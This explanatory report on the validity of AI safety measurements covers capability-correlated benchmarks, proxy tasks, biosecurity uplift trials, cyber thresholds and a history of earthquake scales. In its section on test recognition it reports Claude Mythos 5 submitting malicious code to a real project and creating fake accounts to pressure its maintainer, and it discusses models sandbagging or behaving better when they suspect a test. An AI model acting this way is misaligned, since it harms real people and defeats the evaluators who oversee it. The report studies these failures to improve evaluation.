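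| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Ren and colleagues worry that this allows "safetywashing", in which a company presents gains in general capability as progress on safety. A developer could train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that the model had become more honest.

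A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. If a more knowledgeable chatbot tells nurses the wrong dose less often, patients are safer, and it doesn't matter to the hospital that general capability was the cause. Ren and colleagues were asking a different question, whether safety research adds anything that bigger models would not have brought anyway. The correlation matters to an evaluator mainly when the metric is named after a separate property, such as honesty. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence too. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero.

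Their results on calibration show that a designer can sometimes remove the influence of capability by changing the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a model that always states the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

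Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another reports 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so its score is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. Among the language models Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric that keeps only the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

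These correlations are for 2024 models and might be quite different for 2026 models. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, found recurring problems in what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, the tasks they used and how they scored answers. Voudouris and colleagues pointed out that few of the benchmark articles used statistical tests to support their comparisons, and small leads can easily be noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the top models on a 500-problem mathematics benchmark were within 1 percentage point of each other, while the standard error of a difference was about 3.4 points. *Measuring what Matters*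 mostly shows that designers offered little evidence for their benchmarks, some of which may still measure what they are named after.

### When failing an easier task rules out a dangerous one

Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a real power grid, so they test it on an easier or safer proxy task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumption that any model able to do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. Failing the proxy rules out the dangerous capability only if that assumption holds, as it does when someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Passing the proxy doesn't settle whether the model can do the dangerous task, since most people who can swim a length still can't swim the Channel.

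The assumption fails when there is another way to do the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't write working attack code might still get into a company's network with a stolen password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption for human misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods that no human would use.

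A model can also fail the proxy task despite having the skill. The evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. To reduce failures caused by the evaluation setup, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than the public gets, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Deliberate underperformance would remain a problem, because evaluators can't reliably tell whether they have seen the model's best effort.

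Developers also use proxy tasks to predict what future models will do. They look for a "precursor" capability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is long enough. Suppose a developer tests every four months and the dangerous skill appears three months after its precursor. If the precursor appears two weeks after a test, both skills will be present by the next test. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how long this gap will be, or even whether there will be one.

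They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development of high-risk systems when the justification is inadequate. This rule is demanding because they also argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions.

Even good proxy tests reveal only a minimum level of danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put every danger on one scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the system's true level is *y*ₜ and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance of noticing that it has crossed the threshold is:

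P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

Here *r*(*u*) is how sensitive the tests are at danger level *u*. Suppose the threshold is 6, the true level is 8, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The chance of detection is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If nobody has built tests for levels between 6 and 7.5, only the range from 7.5 to 8 counts, and the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Using a single scale is a strong simplification, because a model can be good at hacking and bad at biology. But the formula shows why finding no danger means little without some idea of which tests are missing.

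Until about 2025, companies could help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks (METR, 2026). Then OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that more recent models score about 52% on a version of that test, compared with about 22% for experts. Once models outscored experts on these proxy tests, evaluators needed another way to find out what people could do with the models.

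### Trials of what people can do with AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI by chance, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is good evidence that AI had an effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the work of making a virus. In one group, 76 participants could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

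Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but the result is compatible with AI more than doubling their chances. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a standard two-sided test.

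The AI group did better on some less demanding outcomes. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached each intermediate step that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

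*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for some problems.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | Answering correctly |
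| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Even so, the effect is too large to dismiss. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The exception was a task in which everyone received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher on that task, perhaps because much of AI's help on the others had been in finding the right information.

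Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better AI is unlikely to explain the gap between their results. The simplest explanation is that AI helps much more with answering questions about laboratory work than with doing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people needed to see how to handle cells.

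But the novices may also have used AI badly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and in the computer-based study the models alone often beat novices who used them. If poor use was the main problem, the benefit could grow as people gain experience, even without better models. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used AI more did better at growing cells. The models have also improved a lot since then, so the trial's results aren't an upper limit on what novices could do with AI today.

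The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%.

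After forecasters learned the trial's real result, Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently expected the risk to rise with novices' laboratory skill, but by less than the fivefold increase in their success rate. This is a judgement about the second causal link, from the property to the harm, which the trial could not measure.

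Amazon sponsored a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with AI, another with only a search engine, and a third with a search engine before revising with AI on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the rating scale, and appear in both new and revised plans.

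Only the radiological plans met this standard. The raters also judged the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's 68% of the time in the radiological domain and 69% of the time in the chemical domain, where there was no material uplift. An evaluator who used the quality of the instructions as a proxy for danger would have rated the two domains as equally worrying.

The revised plans are weaker evidence than the new ones because nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from a second day of thinking. Requiring an effect in both comparisons partly guards against this.

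The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. Beam gave novices less help with planning than Kimi K3 did. This comparison is useful for deciding whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but both models could still be much more helpful than a search engine. If every developer compared its model with the last one released, each could report a small increase in danger while the total kept growing.

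Hong and colleagues report that trials outside biosecurity, in education, software development and political persuasion, have also often produced results that benchmarks did not suggest. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model that recognises an uplift trial may give less help than it could, so that a low result reflects its behaviour in the trial more than its capability.

### Two explanations of a better score

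Models' ability to recognise a test is an even bigger problem when evaluators want to measure a propensity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models on a hacking exercise with live internet access. Some of the models acted against real people and organisations, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 10 such cases in 122 runs. Nine of them occurred in 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

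UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) investigates why the models went beyond what they were meant to do. AISI researchers replayed the exercise in simulations and asked the models about its scope. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

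The attack rate alone can't settle this. Suppose, for example, that a model never attacks when it thinks it is being tested. Its observed attack rate is then the share of runs in which it thinks the situation is real, multiplied by its attack rate in those runs.

| Model | Runs in which it thinks the situation is real | Attacks when it thinks so | Attacks observed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | 32% |
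| New model, better behaved | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| New model, better at spotting tests | 20% | 40% | 8% |

Both new models would score 8%. But if users give them real work and they recognise it as real, one will attack 10% of the time and the other will attack 40% of the time, which is no better than the old model.

The evidence is harder to interpret because awareness of a test can also make a model more likely to attack, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic replayed a different security incident with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It reported that both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. On a charitable reading, those models would have held back in the real world. If so, more awareness would tend to raise the attack rate, so a lower rate would be better evidence of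 improved training.

Mythos 5's claim that "this is only a simulation" may be more an excuse than a belief that guides its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a test.

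Evaluators could try to tell whether the new model's low attack rate comes from better training or from recognising the test by making the test gradually more realistic. If the attack rate rises as the signs of a test disappear, the good score came partly from recognising the test. If it stays low, better training becomes a more likely explanation. Evaluators could also look only at runs where the model never mentions a test, which is easier but less reliable because a model can recognise a test without saying so. These checks can't be conclusive while the situation is still a simulation, which is why Anthropic was cautious about its own replay.

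### How training can break the link

A metric can stop tracking its construct after developers train models to score well on it. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran during them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* uses this case to explain what could happen with AI. An AI developer could cause the same problem without intending to. If training rewards a model for behaving well in tests, the model can earn the reward by getting better at recognising them.

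Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026), argues that validity belongs to a pair, made up of a benchmark and the system that takes it. The same score can support a conclusion about one system and not about another, because developers trained them differently. Suppose two models take a public mathematics test, and evaluators then write new questions of the same kind and difficulty:

| Model | Public test | New questions |
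|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 62% | 61% |
| Later model, trained on similar questions | 88% | 64% |

For the earlier model, the public score is a fair measure of mathematical skill. The later model gained 26 points on the public test but only 3 on the new questions, so most of the gain came from something other than skill, such as familiarity with the test. An evaluator who had validated the test on the earlier model would be wrong to assume that it was still valid for the later one, even though the test itself had not changed.

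This changes how to interpret saturation, which occurs when the top models score so similarly that a benchmark no longer separates them. A study of sixty widely used benchmarks, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises, found high or very high saturation in 29. Schmon argues that saturation is evidence about whether a benchmark still measures the capability. Models may have reached the top because they mastered the skill or because developers trained them for the test. If developers trained them for the test, the usual response of writing harder questions will run into the same problem. Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" setting out what must be true for old evidence of validity to apply to a new system.

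Safety fixes raise the same difficulty even when a developer acts in good faith. After its study found uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at that kind of help and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This was a responsible response, but it may have reduced dangerous help in general or mainly the kind the test detects. Testing the model on new scenarios written by people who had not seen the training examples would show which is closer to the truth.

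The article in Issues in Science and Technology goes further and calls the decay of metrics inevitable. Its claim that AI models learn and adapt during an evaluation is misleading for most current models, whose parameters stay fixed during a test. The adaptation comes later, when a developer trains the next version, so evaluators can slow it down by keeping questions secret and replacing them often. The article still gives sound practical advice, recommending regular checks on whether a metric still correlates with the risk it was meant to track and an expiry date for every major evaluation framework.

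### What the tests cost, and which ones nobody can run

Correlating a safety benchmark with general capability costs very little if the scores already exist. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. That cost falls between METR's estimates for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another. But a benchmark can be reused on each new model within days, whereas four new frontier models came out during the trial.

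METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. If a trial found that a benchmark had understated the risk, the company could tighten its safeguards. Tightening safeguards later would not work for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it. Twice-yearly trials also leave gaps of up to six months in which training could change what the benchmark measures.

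METR expects that studying whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons will be substantially harder than running trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, and there is no established procedure against which to judge their success. Researchers would also need much stricter oversight, because a successful participant might produce something dangerous.

Researchers have to rule out some tests. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers must never let anyone carry out the attack plans outside a controlled setting, so experts can only estimate the chance that a plan would work. Hong and colleagues let people do real laboratory work, but they supplied the equipment and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or put the whole process together. AISI's incident gave unusually direct evidence of how a model treats real people,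 but only because something had gone wrong, and live internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

For the gravest harms, evaluators can test parts of the causal chain with harmless substitutes, but they have to estimate the rest, and those estimates vary widely. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%. A regulator who knew exactly how much AI improved a novice's skill would still face this 200-fold disagreement about the baseline risk.

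## Dividing the choice between stakeholders and scientists

Experiments can't settle how much risk of an outbreak the public should accept, but they can measure how much AI improves a novice's laboratory skills, which a public meeting can't do. As a compromise, stakeholders could decide what to measure and scientists could decide how to measure it, but this division fails if scientists can get a sound measurement only by measuring something else. Ohnesorge argues that this happened with earthquakes.

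### How earthquakes got a magnitude

The first widely used earthquake scales measured intensity, which is how strongly the ground shakes in a particular place and what the shaking does there. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic" and "great disaster". The same earthquake could have a high intensity in one town and a low one 50 km away. Scientists often designed these scales with people in earthquake-prone regions, and residents reported what they had felt and seen. Maps made from these reports helped scientists find faults and could guide decisions about where to tighten building laws or move people away.

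Intensity was a poor quantity, though, because nobody had grounds for saying the step from level III to level V was as big as the step from V to VII. Even ranking by intensity could fail, because a town's seismograph reading might indicate one level and the damage to its buildings another.

In Southern California there was a further problem. Many earthquakes struck almost unpopulated districts or the sea floor, so there was nobody to report them. Richter (1935), in *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, proposed a measure that needed only a seismograph:

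M = log₁₀(A ÷ A₀(d))

Here A is the largest swing that a standard seismograph records at a distance *d* from the epicentre, and A₀(*d*) is the swing that a reference earthquake would cause at the same distance. Dividing by A₀ corrects for the waves weakening as they travel. In Richter's worked example, a seismograph 225 km away records a swing of 5 mm. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and his table gives −3.68 as the logarithm of the reference swing at 225 km, so the magnitude is 0.70 − (−3.68) = 4.38.

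Richter chose the size of the reference earthquake by convention, but only measurements could show whether different seismographs would give the same earthquake similar magnitudes. In February 1932, six stations between 39 and 345 km from an earthquake recorded swings of 0.2 to 6 mm. After correction for distance, the magnitudes from all six fell between 3.13 and 3.54. Richter had hoped only to separate large, moderate and small shocks, but the method turned out to be much finer.

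Magnitude still described a trace on an instrument. The seismologist Keiiti Aki later replaced it with seismic moment, a property of the earthquake's source. Moment is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by how far it slipped and by the rigidity of the rock, so if the same fault slips twice as far, the moment doubles. Seismologists can calculate it from a seismogram:

M₀ = 4πρv³ΔΩ₀

- ρ is the density of the rock that the waves pass through.
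- *v* is the speed of the shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side.
- Δ is the distance to the source.
- Ω₀ is a particular feature of the shear-wave signal.

Moment is a reasonable approximation of the energy released, and seismologists can measure it consistently across regions and instruments. They have also used it to discover details of the Earth's interior. But each earthquake has only one moment, so a town can learn little from it about its own damage. The US Geological Survey notes that, on Richter's scale, an earthquake that kills many people in a city may have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife.

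In Ohnesorge's account, seismologists succeeded by redefining "earthquake size" as something residents had little use for, and by excluding them from designing and testing the new scales. In this century, seismologists had to revive intensity scales to make progress on reducing earthquake risk.

### The alignment dilemma

Ohnesorge turns this history into an argument with three premises:

1. Scientists should align the value-laden choices in a quantitative measure with stakeholders' values.
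2. To quantify a property, scientists have to change the definition and scope of the concept that people used before.
3. Frequently, the new quantity cannot serve the values that the old concept served.

The conclusion is that scientists often should not try to establish an interval scale, which is what Ohnesorge means by quantifying. He doesn't expect readers to accept this. He argues that anyone who wants quantitative measures and accepts the second and third premises has to give up the first, which is the core of stakeholder conventionalism.

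The word "frequently" needs more support than he gives it. Historians have found similar changes of meaning in other sciences, which supports the second premise. The third rests on a single case, and he picked earthquakes because they are a rare success in quantifying something value-laden. One case proves that the conflict can happen but says very little about how often it does. Temperature also changed its meaning as physicists learned to measure it, and people still find it useful when they decide whether to wear a coat. (Ohnesorge doesn't count the choice of thermometers over feelings as value-laden, so temperature is not a direct counterexample.)

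He is more convincing when he asks for evidence from those who want to align measures with values. They assume that scientists could develop a sound quantitative scale in several ways, one for each set of stakeholders. The pilot projects in well-being and mental health don't support this assumption, because nobody has shown that equal steps on the resulting scales represent equal amounts of anything.

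The third premise also depends on whose values count. Richter wrote that "the public interest", as well as research, called for an estimate of the magnitude of each important Californian earthquake. Boore (*The Richter scale*, 1989) reports that scientists have used this magnitude to predict how hard the ground will shake at different distances, which is close to what residents want to know. So although residents lost something when magnitude replaced intensity, they also gained from these predictions.

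Japan provides a more direct challenge. Japanese officials used to judge intensity from what people felt and from surveys of damage. In 1996, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *JMA seismic intensity scale* (1996) defined it by a formula instead:

I = 2 log₁₀(a₀) + 0.94

To find a₀, the agency filters the recorded ground acceleration, in centimetres per second squared, and takes the highest level the shaking reaches or exceeds for a total of at least 0.3 seconds. An a₀ of 10 gives an intensity of 2.94, and an a₀ of 100 gives 4.94. Each place still gets its own number, so a measure can be both quantitative and local.

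This is only a partial counterexample. The instruments record shaking, not panic or collapsed houses, and equal steps in the formula may not match equal steps in damage. Residents also no longer supply the evidence. The measure serves their interest in local shaking, but they take no part in producing it. Whether that is enough depends on whether they wanted a useful number or a say in how officials produce it. Ohnesorge seems to put more weight on the usefulness of the number. He would like a standard of legitimacy that lets researchers make choices stakeholders wouldn't, provided the scale serves stakeholders' interests in the medium or long term, but he has not worked this standard out.

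### Keeping both measures

Even if all three premises are true, they count against quantifying only if the new measure has to replace the old one. Seismologists now use both. USGS has collected intensity reports from the public since 1999 through a website called "Did You Feel It?", which had gathered more than 5 million by 2020 (Quitoriano and Wald, 2020, *USGS "Did You Feel It?"*). The agency combines the reports with instrument readings to map the shaking, and uses the maps to alert other agencies to an earthquake's likely impact. The early-warning system on the US West Coast also uses intensity, rather than magnitude, to decide which areas to alert.

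Each measure helps scientists correct the other. USGS uses an earthquake's magnitude and distance to predict how strong the shaking was in each area, and discards results that are more than three levels away from the prediction. Atkinson and Wald (2007), in *"Did you feel it?" Intensity data*, used public reports to show that earthquakes in the central and eastern United States shake a wider area more strongly than Californian earthquakes of equal magnitude, which a planner who looked only at magnitudes would have missed.

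The reports have faults too, partly because people choose whether to send one, and fewer than 3% of those who do say that they felt nothing. Most also lack the engineering knowledge to grade heavy damage, so Quitoriano and Wald want professionals to assess the highest intensities. Buildings also differ between countries, and the existing European intensity scale does not fit American and New Zealand buildings well. *International seismic standardization is underway* (Denton, 2023) describes work on an international scale that allows for these differences. If it succeeds, intensity will be more comparable and better suited to each place.

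Epoch's capability index resembles magnitude, because a model has the same score wherever people use it. The rate at which a chatbot gives harmful answers in Swahili is more like intensity. The earthquake case is a reason to publish both kinds of number. However, USGS can predict intensity at a given place from magnitude and distance. Nobody has a comparable equation for predicting harm in a hospital from a model's index score, so the hospital needs its own measurement.

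The dilemma also matters less for decisions that don't need an interval scale, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, because stakeholders can then keep their own definition of the harm.

### Four levels of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft, Michigan and Stanford, offer the most developed proposal for dividing the work. *Position* adapts a four-level framework from political science. Its main example is measuring how much an AI system's output demeans social groups.

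| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | All ideas of what demeans any group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Named groups and a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for getting a number | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up counts |
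| Measurements | The results | Counts for a set of real outputs |

They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers for two well-known stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, received only a broad definition of a stereotype. They had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one, and could reach different answers.

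Stakeholders can debate an explicit definition without reading code. Disabled people might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", which they may find demeaning. An auditor might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. Neither has special expertise in the other's objection, so it makes sense to ask them different questions.

The separation also helps evaluators interpret conflicting results. When two tests give different results for the same outputs, at least one is faulty if they use the same definition, but both might be working properly if their definitions differ.

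Wallach and colleagues want stakeholders to stay involved after the definition is finished. Anyone can judge whether an instrument looks reasonable or has bad consequences. In one of their real projects, a review of the list of patterns showed that it missed common slurs. They also accept that cost and feasibility often lead designers to revise the definition, which is a small-scale version of Ohnesorge's second premise. Suppose annotators cannot agree on when "inspirational" is demeaning, so the designers drop it. The counts become more reliable, but the people who approved the original list have not approved this one. Under a fair division of labour, the designers would send the new definition back to them.

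### Value choices in the later steps

Specialists make value choices even when the definition stays the same, for example when they choose annotators. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups have experience of those patterns, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest. If these annotators would give different counts, choosing among them partly means deciding whose judgement matters.

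Adding up the counts also requires choosing how much weight to give each kind of output, and no statistical test can find the right weight. Suppose one model produces 10 patronising compliments in a test and another produces 4 comparisons of people to vermin. With equal weights, the first model looks worse, by 10 to 4. If each comparison to vermin counts three times as much as a compliment, the second looks worse, by 12 to 10.

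Evaluators also have to decide which conversations to sample, a choice that traditionally falls outside the four levels. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) therefore want evaluators to define the contexts and metrics as explicitly as the concept. Someone also has to decide when the evidence of validity is good enough. Wallach and colleagues write that there is no definitive answer, but that the standard should be higher when more is at stake. The stakes depend on who could get hurt, so stakeholders should help judge them as much as statisticians do.

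Some researchers have begun to involve people in these later steps. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), three communities helped shape the rules for judging AI images of their cultural objects. The researchers discuss a tension between participation and scale, and the difficulty of getting software to apply the rules. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) goes further and has community members help design the metric as well as the concept. It would be much harder to design a hacking test this way than a test of these images, on which a community's members are plainly the experts.

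*VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health safety evaluation for chatbots, acknowledges that the people who select a test's contents make many hidden choices. Its 60-day comment period was open to clinicians, developers, advocacy groups and people with lived experience, among others. The evaluation covers only suicidal ideation, a limit meant to keep anyone from reading it as a verdict on mental health in general. Commenters saw the evaluation only after it was announced, so they could probably improve the design more easily than replace it.

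Setting the cut-off has had less attention. *I think this is fair* (2025) notes that little research has involved stakeholders in deciding what level of a fairness metric is acceptable. But the cut-off turns a measurement into a decision, so this is arguably where stakeholders have the strongest claim to a say.

### A cyber threshold, step by step

Before a regulator can set a threshold for AI models that could help criminals attack hospitals, someone has to name the harm. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), researchers compared the cyber thresholds that AI companies have written for themselves. Five companies used the ability to find or exploit previously unknown software flaws as a warning sign, while OpenAI and Meta also used the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. The researchers think companies focus too much on novel threats. A hospital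 with unpatched computers would have reason to agree, because criminals can get into its network through known flaws.

Hospitals, patients and the regulator should help choose which harm to measure. Suppose they settle on an attack that shuts down patient records for a day. Security specialists can turn this into a systematized concept, defined as the chance that the model, working alone, gets into a hospital network and disables the records system.

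Next, someone picks which features of the situation to vary. Specialists will probably propose the number of steps in the attack and how quickly defenders respond. Hospital staff might add the age of the software, which a specialist used to modern companies could overlook. Stakeholders can add features to the list, but experiments have to establish which ones affect the model's success. If there is only enough money to test two features, however, omitting software age would exclude the hospitals that depend on old software.

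Suppose the evaluators measure the response curve below, and everyone accepts it. To set a cut-off, the parties have to compare two errors. A missed danger means that the model goes without safeguards and an attack succeeds. A false alarm means that it gets safeguards although the attack would have failed anyway. If a missed danger is *w* times as bad as a false alarm and the attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, safeguards are worthwhile when

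*pw* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *w*)

For simplicity, this assumes that somebody will try the attack exactly once and that the safeguards would stop it. Suppose the developer considers a missed danger as bad as a false alarm, the regulator considers it 9 times as bad, and a patients' group 49 times as bad. Their cut-offs are then 50%, 10% and 2%.

| Steps in the attack | Model's success rate | Developer requires safeguards | Regulator requires safeguards | Patients' group requires safeguards |
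|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 32 | 4% | No | No | Yes |

The three parties agree on every success rate but want different thresholds. If a typical hospital attack takes 16 steps, the developer would release the model without safeguards and the other two would not. More testing won't resolve that disagreement. But if a typical attack takes 8 steps, all three want safeguards and don't need to argue about weights.

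Some disagreements that look like clashes of values are about facts, such as how many people will attempt an attack, which the response curve does not measure. Suppose criminals will make five independent attempts at the 16-step attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which is high enough to require safeguards even under the developer's weights. Five attempts will add less if the model fails because it lacks some skill, since it may then fail every time for the same reason. If there is only a one-in-twenty chance that anyone will try even once, the chance of a successful attack falls to 1%, and not even the patients' group would require safeguards.

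The choice of cut-off also affects how much testing the evaluators need. If the 20% comes from 5 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%. The developer can be fairly sure the true rate is below 50%, but the regulator cannot be sure it is above 10%. Someone must decide whether to act on the best estimate or wait for more attempts, which again depends on how bad a missed danger would be. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards when it only suspected that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which suggests it considered a missed danger the worse error.

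The two errors harm different people. Patients and hospitals suffer most from a missed danger, and many of them have never dealt with the developer. The developer loses sales from a false alarm, which is a reason not to let it set *w* alone, but false alarms also hurt defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the skills that help criminals exploit flaws also help defenders find and fix them, and that defenders may have only a brief advantage. The argument is good, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in it. A hospital's security team might want a model that its patients want restricted, so the hospital may not have a single value of *w*.

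Existing thresholds mostly leave these trade-offs unstated. The comparison of companies' cyber thresholds found that they generally lack explicit probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also says that developers use capability as a proxy for risk instead of stating how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but says that important numbers remain uncertain. Expected harm is a good basis because the regulator has to write down the number of attempts and the damage from each, so others can dispute them. Someone must still make a value judgement about how much a harm matters, such as a day without patient records.

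### What evaluators need for different tasks

How much authority each side should have depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the metric.

| Task | Advice from stakeholder conventionalism | Advice from causal validity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Agree on the use and on how to weight its parts | Check that more of the property produces a higher score |
| Triggering safeguards | Agree on the harm and on how bad each error is | Measure accurately near the cut-off, and check that crossing it means more danger |
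| Forecasting | Agree on which outcome to predict | Find out what drives the outcome and whether it will still do so in new conditions |
| Holding a developer to account | Agree on a public rule in advance | Show that the system caused the harm, if the penalty is for harm |

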